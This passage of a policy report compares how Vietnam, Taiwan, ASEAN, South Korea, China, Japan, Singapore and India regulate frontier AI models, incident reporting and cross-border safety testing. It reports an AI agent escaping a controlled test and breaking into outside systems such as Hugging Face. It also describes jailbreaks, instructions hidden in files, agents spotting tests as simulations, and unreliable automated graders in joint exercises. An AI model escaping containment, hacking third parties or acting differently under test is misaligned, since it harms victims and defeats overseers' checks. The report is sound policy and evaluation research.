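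General-purpose models still appear by name in Articles 16 and 18, which commit the state to investing in them and prioritizing research on them. Article 6 of the decree explicitly exempts a model from the classification rules unless it is a component of a specific AI system. There is no compute threshold, so a company that trained a model with 10^27 FLOP would have nothing to classify until it or someone else turned the model into a product.

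The law regulates model developers most directly after something has gone wrong. After a serious incident, developers and providers must promptly fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The decree requires a preliminary report within 72 hours of confirming an emergency or a loss of control, and within five working days for other serious incidents. A report on the remedy is due 15 days after that. Reporting does not count as an admission of fault, which should make companies somewhat more willing to do it.

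Vietnam's reporting duty covers only incidents that happen while a system is operating. The law's definition of a serious incident includes an event that only creates a risk of significant harm, while Viet An Law's summary of the decree lists events that have already caused such harm. If officials follow the narrower definition, a provider might not have to report an agent that broke out of its restrictions but did no damage.

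The Prime Minister could add new systems to the high-risk list without going back to the National Assembly. For instance, an entry for public chatbots that give expert help with weapons would cover the product and indirectly pressure the developer of the model behind it. To regulate the model before anyone builds a product from it, the government would also have to change the decree.

### From writing aid to medical triage

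Suppose a hospital in Da Nang buys a writing assistant from a Vietnamese software company. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model trained in California. At first, only the staff use it, to correct letters and shorten internal reports.

The software company is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. Decree 142 keeps many internal and office-support tools out of the upper tiers, so the company can probably classify the assistant as low-risk. It does not have to notify the ministry. The company and the hospital would have to report a serious incident, and to answer officials' questions if there were signs of a violation.

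A year later, the hospital wants patients to describe their symptoms to the same assistant, which will tell them how urgently they need a doctor. This change of purpose creates new risks, so the hospital must work with the software company to review the classification. If the hospital launches the service under its own name, it becomes a provider as well as a deployer and must classify the service itself.

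Medical triage isn't on the high-risk list, whose two health care entries cover robots that help with surgery or treat patients. The service is probably medium-risk, because patients might not realise that they are talking to a machine. Before launch, the provider must therefore prepare a dossier on the service's purpose, users, main input data and safeguards, notify the ministry, and make sure that patients know they are dealing with AI.

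None of these steps requires an outside body to test whether the assistant recognises a heart attack. Article 6 of the law calls for stricter risk management in health care, including reliability under real conditions, and the health ministry can write detailed rules. Laws on medical products may also apply. If the assistant misjudged a patient's chest pain, the patient could not use the special compensation rule, which covers only high-risk systems. The patient would have to base a claim on a breach of the law or on ordinary civil liability.

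The hospital might instead show the advice only to its nurses. Viet An Law explains that the medium tier excludes some systems that do not serve the public directly, so this version could stay in the low tier, where the hospital would have fewer duties. A nurse on a crowded ward might still follow the advice as readily as a patient would.

Finally, suppose an engineering company uses the same model to control a robot that treats patients on a doctor's orders, without anyone confirming each adjustment.

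| Use of the same model | Likely tier | Check before launch | Foreign provider's local presence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff correct letters | Low | Provider's own classification | None |
| Patients receive triage advice | Medium | Provider's dossier and notice to the ministry | None |
| Robot treats patients without confirmation of each adjustment | High | Certification by an outside body | Commercial presence or authorised representative |

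The model's parameters are identical in all three cases. When the hospital changes its plans, the Californian developer has no new duty unless it also provides the finished service, and it may never learn of the change. The tier also would not rise if the developer discovered that the model could help design a pathogen. Classifying by use suits ordinary hospital applications but does very little to address such a danger.

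### Taiwan's Act for the government

Taiwan's legislature chose a basic act, a short law that sets principles and instructs the government to develop policies and rules. Stanford FSI's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act Can Be a Model for Asia* counts only 20 clauses in the Act. Its seven principles include human autonomy, safety, transparency and accountability. According to Li and Hsiung in *AI Watch*, the Act imposes no obligations on the private sector, so it doesn't go as far as Japan's law, which at least instructs companies to cooperate with the government.

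Under the Act, the National Science and Technology Council is the central authority, and the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, must set up a special committee on AI strategy. The Ministry of Digital Affairs must develop a risk classification framework that fits international practice (Baker McKenzie, 2026). A developer would not breach the Act by releasing a dangerous model in Taipei. Officials who ignored these instructions would be failing to carry out the law, but the practical remedy would usually be political.

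Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs has since issued version 1.0 of its AI Risk Classification Framework under Article 16, according to the law firm MoFo. The framework helps sector regulators judge AI risks and write their own rules. A company in Vietnam can find its duties by looking up its system in that country's list, but a company in Taiwan must wait for its sector's regulator to attach duties to a level of risk.

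If the Da Nang hospital's triage service opened in Taichung, Taiwan's health authorities could use the framework to treat it as high-risk and require clinical testing. The financial regulator could reach a different result for a bank that used the same model to answer customers' questions. This lets people who understand hospitals write the rules for hospitals. But a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector, so each regulator may reasonably assume that another is responsible for dangers such as help with hacking.

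Several rules that would affect companies are still due. For high-risk uses, the government must define who is liable and set up remedies, compensation or insurance, according to Law.asia's *AI Basic Act*. Li and Hsiung also report that more draft laws are under consideration and that some sectors already have their own initiatives. For example, the financial regulator published non-binding guidelines on AI in 2024.

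Stanford FSI presents the Act as a possible model for Asia. The Act would be easy to copy because a government can agree on principles and assign responsibilities without first deciding what every company must do. A country that copied it would still have to pass another law before it could demand a frontier developer's test results.

### Bills in four neighbouring countries

Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and the Philippines have chosen different routes, and Malaysia has the clearest timetable.

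- **Malaysia:** Until parliament passes the bill expected in early 2027, the country's general AI guidelines remain voluntary.
- **Indonesia:** The communications ministry prepared two presidential regulations in 2025, one on a national AI roadmap and one on AI ethics. The president had signed neither by the end of that year.
- **Thailand:** The electronic transactions agency consulted the public in 2025 on principles for an AI law that would let sector regulators decide which uses are high-risk. The proposal was still a draft at the end of that year.
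- **Philippines:** Legislators filed many AI bills in the Congress that opened in July 2025, including proposals for a national AI commission. None had become law by the end of 2025.

### What ASEAN's guides ask

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published its Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It is non-binding guidance for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI for commercial purposes. Its seven principles are close to Singapore's and include fairness, security, human-centred design and accountability.

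The practical advice is that an organisation should first make specific people responsible for AI and train them. It should then decide how closely humans need to supervise each system, based on how likely and how severe the harm from a mistake would be. A person may approve every decision, monitor the system and step in when necessary, or leave it to act alone. The organisation should also manage its data, test and monitor each system, and tell users when and how it uses AI. A hospital that followed this advice would probably keep a clinician involved in triage, even though Vietnam's list does not mention it.

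ASEAN added an expanded guide on generative AI in January 2025. It discusses false answers, deepfakes, leaks of confidential information, copyright infringement and bias. It recommends policies in nine areas that closely follow Singapore's framework, including testing, incident reporting, security, and research on safety and alignment (making models behave as people intend). These policies come closer to frontier oversight than anything in Vietnam's risk tiers.

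Both guides are voluntary, and neither sets a compute threshold or pass mark for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release. They are mainly useful for giving governments with few AI specialists a common starting point for national rules, alongside ASEAN's newer cooperation on AI safety. A ministry could use the 2025 guide's advice on testing and incident reporting to write duties for model developers that Vietnam's legislators left out.

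## Where do the rules leave a frontier model unchecked, and where do they overlap?

Asian rules leave the largest gaps before a frontier model's release and after a failure that leaks no personal data. Chinese officials review a public chatbot before launch, but they mostly check its content. South Korea can make a developer assess dangerous abilities, but only if the model meets the compute threshold and two other conditions. In most other places, the developer decides whether to test at all. But the same chatbot can fall under several countries' rules on labels, local representatives and personal data, because governments could build those rules on older law.

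### A count of rules in twenty jurisdictions

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published the most detailed survey of rules on general-purpose AI. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official sources in twenty jurisdictions. They kept 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that deal with general-purpose AI or with risks specific to it. They recorded every provision in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibiting and monitoring dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

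If a complete search found nothing in one of these areas, the researchers recorded a confirmed absence. Their dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences, so readers can tell a country without a rule from one that nobody has examined.

The survey covers only jurisdictions without a frontier developer, which excludes China, and its sample also leaves out Vietnam. Its results for East, Southeast and South Asia therefore come from South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and Taiwan, and omit the region's strictest pre-launch check and its most detailed system of risk tiers.

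The counts also have limitations. The researchers generally made one record per section of a document, so a long voluntary guideline can produce more records than a short statute with strict duties. They coded what each text requires and did not study whether companies comply. They based their categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which they acknowledge makes the EU look more complete. Nobody on the team was proficient in Korean, so they used AI-assisted translation, checked it by translating the results back, and consulted experts where the versions differed. As a check, they also removed twelve documents that had qualified only because they define generative AI, and the main pattern became stronger.

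Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for 44 of those. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification, of which six are in binding law and only two apply to the organisation that built the model. Ninety of the 136 let an organisation test itself, and 30 allow for an independent tester. Most name a kind of test but do not specify what result counts as a failure.

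Incident reporting rules are even weaker. The researchers found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting, and 19 of these state no consequence for failing to report. Only three set both a deadline and a consequence, two from the EU and one covering AI in Brazil's courts. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but none of the safety institutes among these bodies can force a developer to fix or withdraw a model. The European AI Office can, but it is a regulator within the European Commission rather than a safety institute.

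Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but they later count Article 30 of the Korean AI Basic Act as one. The abstract is closer to the truth, because Article 30 mainly supports voluntary verification and certification, and only asks companies to try to obtain them for high-impact AI. The binding Korean duty to assess risk is in Article 32, which the researchers count under risk assessment.

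### Results for five Asian jurisdictions

| Jurisdiction | Documents | Provisions | Binding law | Reporting of serious AI incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 8 provisions | Voluntary, for financial companies |
| Japan | 5 | 25 | None | Only within government and its contracts |
| Singapore | 13 | 27 | 3 documents | Proposed, with no severity threshold yet |
| India | 9 | 20 | 1 document | Five provisions, none for model developers |

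Japan and Singapore have more provisions than South Korea, but South Korea is the only jurisdiction in the sample that has, on its own initiative, written binding rules that link a definition to a compute threshold and then to a duty to assess risk.

A developer must submit the results of its incident response to the science minister, but Schwab and colleagues found no channel in the Act or its Decree for reporting a serious incident when it happens. A draft notification that might create one was still out for consultation in August 2026, so the 24-hour deadline in the ministry's guidance was probably not binding then.

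The only Korean reporting provision found is in the financial regulator's AI guidelines of January 2026. It asks financial companies to report immediately when an AI incident that could threaten the wider financial system has occurred or may occur. The provision therefore covers near misses, and no jurisdiction in the sample makes reporting those mandatory. The guidelines are voluntary, but a bank that ignores them can expect its supervisor to ask about it at the next inspection.

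**Singapore**'s generative AI framework covers models based on their output, so it includes a small image generator but not a powerful general model that generates no content. Singapore also has three of the sample's four sectoral provisions that evaluate the model itself rather than a product built on it, but none of the four is enforceable.

**India's** documents cover all four areas, but only its rules for online platforms are binding. **Japan** has no binding provisions, although its procurement guideline uses mandatory language towards officials.

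**Taiwan** has no provision on reporting serious incidents. The summary table shows that it has general guidance on evaluation, but the text lists it among the places with nothing. Taiwan's risk classification framework, issued on 7 July 2026, directs sector authorities to consider fifteen kinds of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few Asian documents mention. Developers do not have to test for the weapons risk.

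### A Chinese-led assessment of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) fills part of the geographic gap. The November report assesses how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI risks, including China, Vietnam, Indonesia and Thailand as well as Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India. The conference is an international organisation based in Beijing. The writing group came from the conference, Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. One of the three co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge. Contributors included companies that the rules would cover, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax.

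The assessors answered yes or no to 130 factual questions about each country, such as whether it has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the answers into 22 indicators and gave each indicator one of five grades. The two highest grades mean that a country has "relatively stable arrangements". The assessors counted laws and institutions in place on 31 August 2026, and enforcement and other actions since January 2024. They did not combine the grades into a national score or ranking.

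| Indicator | Countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
| Red-teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits | Fewer than 40% |
| Managing agents' permissions and responsibility for them | About one-third |
| Sharing risk information and holding exercises across borders | Fewer than 30% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About one-quarter |
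| Dividing responsibility among developers, providers and users | About one-quarter |
| Reducing risks and controlling deployment | About one-fifth |

These grades measure something broader than legal control over frontier models. A filing scheme counts as a deployment control, even if officials use it mainly to check political content. Published tests by a country's own companies count towards its red-teaming capacity. The assessors recorded "no" whenever they could not find public evidence, so the grades may understate how prepared a secretive government is.

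Thirteen countries appear in both surveys. Both research teams found that governments have created institutions faster than working duties, and that incident reporting is especially weak. Their agreement is fairly strong evidence because the teams work in different political settings and counted different things. The World Internet Conference also recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment and setting capability thresholds in advance when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. China's filing rules do not yet require either.

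### Two models in six countries

Suppose an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a Chinese company has trained a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The American company sells access in South Korea, Japan, Singapore, India and Vietnam, but not in mainland China. The Chinese company runs a chatbot in China and publishes its model's weights, which companies in the other five countries download to build their own services. Both models could help an attacker disable a hospital's computers.

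The difference in compute is a poor measure of the difference in danger. Prabhakar and colleagues report that in mid-2026, outside testers found a gap of only three to eight months between the best Chinese models and the best closed American ones. The EU would presume that both models carry systemic risk.

**China.** The Chinese company files its chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), but nobody has to measure how well the model can hack, and no separate rule covers the weights. After launch, the company must report unlawful content it discovers. Since November 2025, network operators in China have also had to report significant cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. The American company has no duties under the filing rules while it stays out of the Chinese market.

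**South Korea.** The American model exceeds the compute threshold, so its developer must assess the risks if the model also meets the other two conditions. The science ministry can question the results and order corrections, but the law does not require an independent test. The Chinese model reaches only half the threshold, so Article 32 does not apply to it, even though it could do the same damage to the hospital. A Korean company that builds a service on it would still have to tell users they are dealing with AI.

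In Japan, neither developer has to assess its model. The safety institute can test a model if the developer agrees. A ministry that buys a service based on either model runs its own checks and can require the supplier to report failures. For the Chinese model, the supplier would probably be a Japanese company that had no part in training it.

**Singapore.** Both developers can use the government's published tests or ignore them. The government has also promised to test frontier models itself. It could download the Chinese model without permission because the weights are open, although open weights also make a model harder to control. It would need the American company's help to test the closed model without its safeguards. If the testers found something alarming, they could publish a warning but could not order either developer to act.

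India's government recommends risk assessment and human control but does not require them of model developers. A hospital attacked with either model would have to notify CERT-In, the country's cyber emergency team, within six hours, but the developer would not have to explain what its model contributed to the attack.

**Vietnam.** The law covers neither model until it becomes part of a product. The American company then classifies its own chatbot, and a Vietnamese company that builds a chatbot on the Chinese weights classifies that one. Inspectors can check both classifications later. The Vietnamese company would also have to report serious incidents, although it knows much less about the model than the developer does. It is unclear whether a foreign developer that only publishes weights online counts as taking part in AI activities in Vietnam.

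| Country | Model | Is it in scope? | Who assesses it before release? | Who checks the assessment? | Who must be told of a serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | American | No, because it is not on offer | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| China | Chinese | Only as a public service | Developer, mainly for content | Provincial office and the CAC | The CAC, for unlawful content and significant cyber incidents |
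| South Korea | American | Yes, if it meets all three conditions | Developer | Science ministry, from the developer's own results | Science ministry; guidance sets 24 hours |
| South Korea | Chinese | Not under Article 32 | Nobody | Nobody | No AI authority |
| Japan | Both | Guidance only | Developer, if it wishes | A ministry, if it buys the service | The buying ministry, under its contract |
| Singapore | Both | Guidance only | Developer, if it wishes | Nobody | No AI authority |
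| India | Both | Guidance only | Developer, if it wishes | Nobody | CERT-In, by the organisation under attack |
| Vietnam | American | Only as a finished product | The developer classifies its product | Inspectors, after launch | Science ministry |
| Vietnam | Chinese | Only inside a local product | The local company classifies its product | Inspectors, after launch | Science ministry, by the local company |

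No country in the table requires an outside body to test either model for hacking ability before release. South Korea comes closest to regulating that ability, but it would have to lower its compute threshold to cover the Chinese model. China could cover its own developer's model by adding a capability test to the filing standard. The test would also have to examine the weights on their own, because the Chinese chatbot's filter does not apply when a company in Hanoi runs a downloaded copy of the model.

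### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An incident involving OpenAI shows how little the reporting rules cover. On 21 July 2026, the company disclosed that an agent running on some of its most advanced models had escaped from a controlled security test. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) reports that the agent reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week after the disclosure, ZDNet Korea reported that OpenAI's agents had also entered a test environment run by a customer of Modal Labs, an American cloud company.

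No Asian rule clearly required OpenAI to report the break-in. The best argument for such a duty rests on South Korean law. OpenAI does business there, and Article 32 covers the whole life cycle of a qualifying system. But the ministry has not publicly named any qualifying model, and it could read the Act as excluding models still in internal testing. In addition, the reporting deadline was in guidance, and the harm took place outside South Korea.

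The other five countries offer even less. China's rules for generative AI exempt development that does not serve the public in mainland China. Vietnam requires reports only about systems in operation. Japan could have asked OpenAI for information, but OpenAI could have declined. Singapore had no reporting duty for model failures. India's CERT-In might have argued that Hugging Face owed it a notice because the company has users there, but that notice would have come from the victim.

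The location of the incident explains only part of this. If the agents had broken into an online platform in Seoul, South Korea's network law would have required the platform to notify the authorities within 24 hours. A company in Mumbai would have had six hours to tell CERT-In. Both duties fall on the victim, which may see an intrusion without knowing that an AI agent caused it.

The victim of an intrusion by an AI agent may not notice it. In September 2026, OpenAI was notifying dozens of governments, universities and public bodies about its agents' activity, ZDNet Korea reported. While looking for information, the agents had bypassed security measures or attacked weaknesses on outside websites. The targets included the University of New Mexico and an Australian health body. A six-hour deadline that starts when the victim notices an attack is of little use if the victim first hears of the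 attack from the developer.

In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that an agent had broken into a government website. The government considered the company's disclosure insufficient, and in November it announced plans for a dedicated regulator and a law requiring independent evaluations and incident reports from frontier companies that want to do business in Australia, according to ZDNet Korea. It still has to settle the criteria and timetable. Australia plans to impose these duties without having a frontier developer of its own, so Japan, Singapore or India could also attach a similar duty to market access.

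Even a good national reporting duty would give each government only part of the information. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting provision in their sample has one organisation report on its own system, product or service. None of the documents creates a body to combine reports from several developers and look for a common cause. A regulator that received only one local victim's report in July could easily have treated it as an ordinary hack.

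### Labels, representatives and personal data

Overlaps are most common where a government could give an existing regulator a new task. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 bodies that oversee general-purpose AI in some way, and almost four in five existed before AI became part of their work. Such a body already has staff, legal powers and a list of companies to supervise. But its duties usually concern the harm it was created to deal with, so a model failure that causes no data breach, service outage or suspicious payment may trigger no report, however serious it is.

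Labelling is the most visible overlap. A company that offers an image generator across the region has to satisfy labelling rules in China, South Korea, India and Vietnam. In South Korea, a hidden watermark and a single notice to the user can be enough for an ordinary picture, while China normally also requires a visible label.

The company could combine the strictest requirements into one label, or vary the label by country. Either would cost little compared with retraining a model. The duplication is a nuisance, but the rules address a real problem, since the World Internet Conference lists false and synthetic content among the risks that already do substantial harm. However, labelling an image correctly does not show whether the model that made it can attack a hospital.

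Requirements to appoint **local representatives** can also overlap. A large American developer may need one representative in South Korea under the AI Basic Act and another under the privacy law, although one local office could probably fill both roles. CERT-In expects foreign companies that serve Indian users to name a contact, and Vietnam may require a contact or representative if the product is high-risk. These duties depend on a company's size, customers or products, so a Chinese company that only publishes weights may need no representative in any of these countries, even if thousands of local businesses use its model.

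**Personal data** breaches trigger the most reports. Suppose the American company's chatbot leaked users' private conversations in all five of its Asian markets, seriously enough to trigger each country's law. The company would have to notify the authorities within 72 hours in South Korea and Vietnam, within three days of its own assessment in Singapore, and within roughly three to five days in Japan. In India, it would have six hours to report the leak to CERT-In, and the new data protection law will require a separate notice starting in 2027. But if the company's agent broke out of a test and attacked another firm, it is not clear that the company would have to report this to any of these governments.

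Privacy regulators can also act faster than AI regulators. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot app in South Korea in January 2025, a year before the AI Basic Act took effect. The Personal Information Protection Commission asked how the company handled users' data and found shortcomings. On 15 February, DeepSeek suspended new downloads from Korean app stores on the commission's recommendation. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

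In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included users' prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped that transfer and changed its privacy policy, and downloads resumed on 28 April.

The commission had a clear legal basis and got a specific correction in only about ten weeks. It had no reason to examine whether the model could help somebody write malicious software or design a pathogen, because privacy law does not cover those risks. Throughout the suspension, anyone in South Korea could still download DeepSeek's model weights and run them without the app.

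## Can a safety test done in one country count in another?

A safety evaluation done in one Asian country has no automatic legal effect in another. No government in the region has published an arrangement for accepting a foreign test of a frontier model in place of its own, and few legally require such a test. Cooperation on testing methods has gone further. Safety institutes from ten jurisdictions, three of them Asian, have worked on joint tests since 2024, and the results show that two careful teams can easily get different scores for the same model.

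### Four levels of interoperability

Interoperability here means how far one country can use another's tests. It has four levels, and each builds on the one before.

- **Shared vocabulary:** Both countries mean the same thing by terms such as "red-teaming" or "serious incident".
- **Shared methods:** Their testers use the same tasks, settings and scoring rules.
- **Comparable results:** Two teams that test the same model get nearly the same score, so a gap between two models reflects the models and not the testers.
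- **Mutual recognition:** One authority accepts the other's result or certificate where its own law requires one.

Suppose the science ministry in Seoul receives a report from Singapore on an American model's hacking ability. With a shared vocabulary, Korean officials would understand the report, and with shared methods, their own institute could repeat the test. If the results were comparable, officials could rank the model against others tested in Seoul. The developer would still face a second test unless the two countries recognized each other's tests.

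| Level | Existing efforts | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | ISO/IEC definitions; mappings between national frameworks | Largely in place |
| Shared methods | The institutes' joint guidance of July 2026; free testing software | Partly in place, mostly among the ten members |
| Comparable results | Three joint testing exercises | Achieved on a simple maths test after corrections; still poor for agents |
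| Mutual recognition | A Chinese proposal to explore it | None for frontier models |

### AI Verify and the international standards

AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that Singapore's digital regulator launched in 2022. Companies use it to check AI systems against eleven principles, such as transparency, safety and robustness, by running technical tests and documenting their own procedures. The original tests suited conventional systems, such as software that scores loan applications. A companion toolkit, Moonshot, added benchmarks and red-teaming for language models in 2024, and anyone can download both toolkits.

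Singapore has mapped AI Verify to other frameworks, including the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A mapping pairs each requirement in one document with its closest match in the other, so a bank that has completed AI Verify can see which NIST recommendations it already meets and avoid documenting them twice. Japan's safety institute has mapped its country's business guidelines to the same NIST framework, so officials in Tokyo and Singapore can use it as a common reference.

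These mappings belong on the lowest level. Two frameworks can both call for robustness testing without either setting a pass mark, and even a perfect match would not oblige any authority to accept another country's test.

The main standards from ISO and IEC, the two international standards bodies, go further in some respects:

- ISO/IEC 22989 defines common AI terms.
- ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including who is responsible and how it assesses risk. Outside auditors can certify compliance.
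- ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those auditors.
- ISO/IEC 17025 covers the competence of testing laboratories in any field.

A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 may be accepted abroad, because national accreditation bodies already recognise one another's work in many industries. But it covers only the company's procedures, so a developer could hold a valid certificate and still release a model that gives expert help with a cyberattack. ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing laboratories, is closer to what frontier testing needs, but laboratories normally seek accreditation for particular methods that have been shown to be reliable, which few tests of dangerous capabilities have been.

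### Who does the testing in Asia

| Body | Status | Work relevant to frontier testing |
|---|---|---|
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Founded in February 2024 within a government IT agency | Guides to safety evaluation and red-teaming; co-led one joint exercise |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Part of Nanyang Technological University; named in May 2024 | Led or co-led all three joint exercises |
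| South Korea's AI Safety Institute | Founded in November 2024 within a state research institute | Guideline for the AI Basic Act; tests in the third joint exercise |
| IndiaAI Safety Institute | Announced in January 2025; works through universities and other partners | No part in the joint exercises |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Association of Chinese institutions, launched in 2025 | Exchanges with foreign institutes; its members do the testing |
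| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory that also trains large models | Framework and tests for frontier risks |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Safety benchmark, gradings and certificates |

The institutes in Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India cannot compel developers to cooperate, so they test open-weight models, pay for ordinary access or negotiate. IANS's *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI* (2026) reports that South Korea's institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in June 2026, and that OpenAI already had agreements with the institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. The two sides will exchange technical information and develop an assessment framework suited to Korean language and society. They left the details to later meetings,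 and the ministry did not announce any right to test models before release.

Japan and South Korea have also begun to work together directly. Their AI safety institutes held a first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with about 30 participants (春夏冬, 2026, *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*). The Korean team presented its model evaluations and red-teaming of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text.

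Singapore is also building a private testing industry. *AI도 출시 전 '안전검사'…AIDX가 키우는 싱가포르 제3자 검증 생태계* (정, 2026) describes AIDX, a company with a database of about 10,000 test cases in areas such as threatening content, cultural bias and personal data. AIDX's chief executive argues that a safe model does not guarantee a safe service. A foreign test of a model could therefore replace only part of the testing a hospital chatbot needs, because the hospital adds its own instructions, data and tools.

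### The network and its joint exercises

The institutes cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until late 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, as listed in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China and India are not members.

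The new name reflects a narrower purpose. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes the network as refocused on the science of evaluation. The US member, CAISI (2026), promised to advocate in the network for American interests and "gold-standard measurement science". Neither aim includes recognising other members' test results in law.

By October 2026 the network had published three joint exercises.

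| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Unnamed open and closed models |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | Ten | Nine, in the test of fraud and data leaks |
| Tasks | School maths, reading, multilingual knowledge | Harmful requests, jailbreaks, hacking | Fraud, data leaks and hacking by AI agents |

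The pilot came closest to checking whether results from different countries are comparable, because three institutes gave the same questions to the same model. On school maths problems, the model scored 89.9 percent in Singapore's test, 94.8 percent in the United Kingdom's and 96.4 percent in the United States'. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to the software that extracted the model's answers and to limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's result rose to 96.2 percent after these faults were corrected.

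The reading test results were harder to reconcile. The British team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3. The American team told it to reason step by step, spent longer improving the instructions, and got 82.7. Both scores are valid, but the British one shows how the model performs with little help, while the American one is closer to what it can do with a skilled user.

**The second exercise** tested whether safeguards hold in different languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and native speakers at the institutes reviewed the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that reviewers accepted an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers and 73.7 percent of the other's. The models were weakest against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around their safeguards. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili,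 at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

The testers also used a third model as an automated grader. Its ratings differed from the human reviewers' on 18.9 percent of Japanese answers, 15.0 percent of Telugu answers and 10.6 percent of Mandarin answers. The grader often accepted answers that began with a warning but then gave harmful help. A regulator in Tokyo who relied on the grader's scores alone could easily overestimate how safe the models were in Japanese.

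In the hacking part of this exercise, the British institute ran 800 attempts on a public benchmark and 130,000 on one France had developed internally. The testers agreed on prompts in advance and used the same British software, Inspect. This made the review considerably shorter than in the pilot, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

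The third exercise tested agents rather than chatbots. The testers gave each agent 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools such as email and banking. A safe agent would refuse to commit fraud, ignore malicious instructions hidden in a file, and ask before sending data to an unclear recipient. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger, closed model passed 46 percent of the tasks on average and the smaller, open model 23 percent.

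Automated graders did even worse on agents. One grader disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 percent. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A few agents also identified the test as a simulation, and some carried out the harmful task while warning against doing so in the real world. The main results come from one run per model and language, so they are stronger evidence that agents are hard to test than that any particular language is safest.

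An institute can belong to the network without having run many tests itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did. Singapore and the United Kingdom ran models in all three exercises, Japan only in the second and South Korea only in the third. Canada and Kenya have no recorded model runs, although Kenya designed ten new fraud tasks. Published reports may understate smaller roles. Still, mutual recognition requires each side to trust the other's measurements, and most pairs of institutes have never independently measured the same thing and compared results.

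### Two institutes, one model, two answers

Suppose the institutes in Singapore and Tokyo test the same open-weight model on 40 hacking challenges. In each challenge, the model must break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. It always solves eight and never solves 16. On the other 16, each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success.

Singapore allows one attempt per challenge. Its expected score is

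(8 + 16 × 0.2) / 40 = 28 percent.

Tokyo allows ten attempts and counts a challenge as solved if any of them succeeds. If each attempt has probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For the 16 uncertain challenges, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 0.89. Tokyo's expected score is therefore

(8 + 16 × 0.89) / 40 = 56 percent.

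If both governments treated 50 percent as dangerous, the model would be acceptable in Singapore and dangerous in Japan. The assumption that many tasks are uncertain is realistic. In the third exercise, two models each had mixed results on about half the tasks in one hacking benchmark, solving them on some attempts and failing on others.

A good report would give both scores, because Tokyo's is the better guide if an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, while Singapore's is more relevant if a failed first attempt would trigger an alarm.

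Other differences can widen the gap. If a translation error made two of the eight easy challenges impossible in Japanese, a one-attempt score would fall from 28 to 23 percent although the model had not changed. The joint exercises offer real examples of each cause:

| What differs | What the joint exercises found | What a shared protocol must fix |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | One model's hacking score fell from 67.5 to 62.0 percent with different instructions | Standard instructions, and how long testers may spend improving them |
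| Tools | Without its Python tool, one agent used about 13 times as many tokens and another about 120 times as many | Tools, internet access, and limits on time and tokens |
| Attempts | Many tasks succeeded only some of the time | Number of attempts and the scoring rule |
| Language | Graders were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili | Checked translations and human review of a sample |
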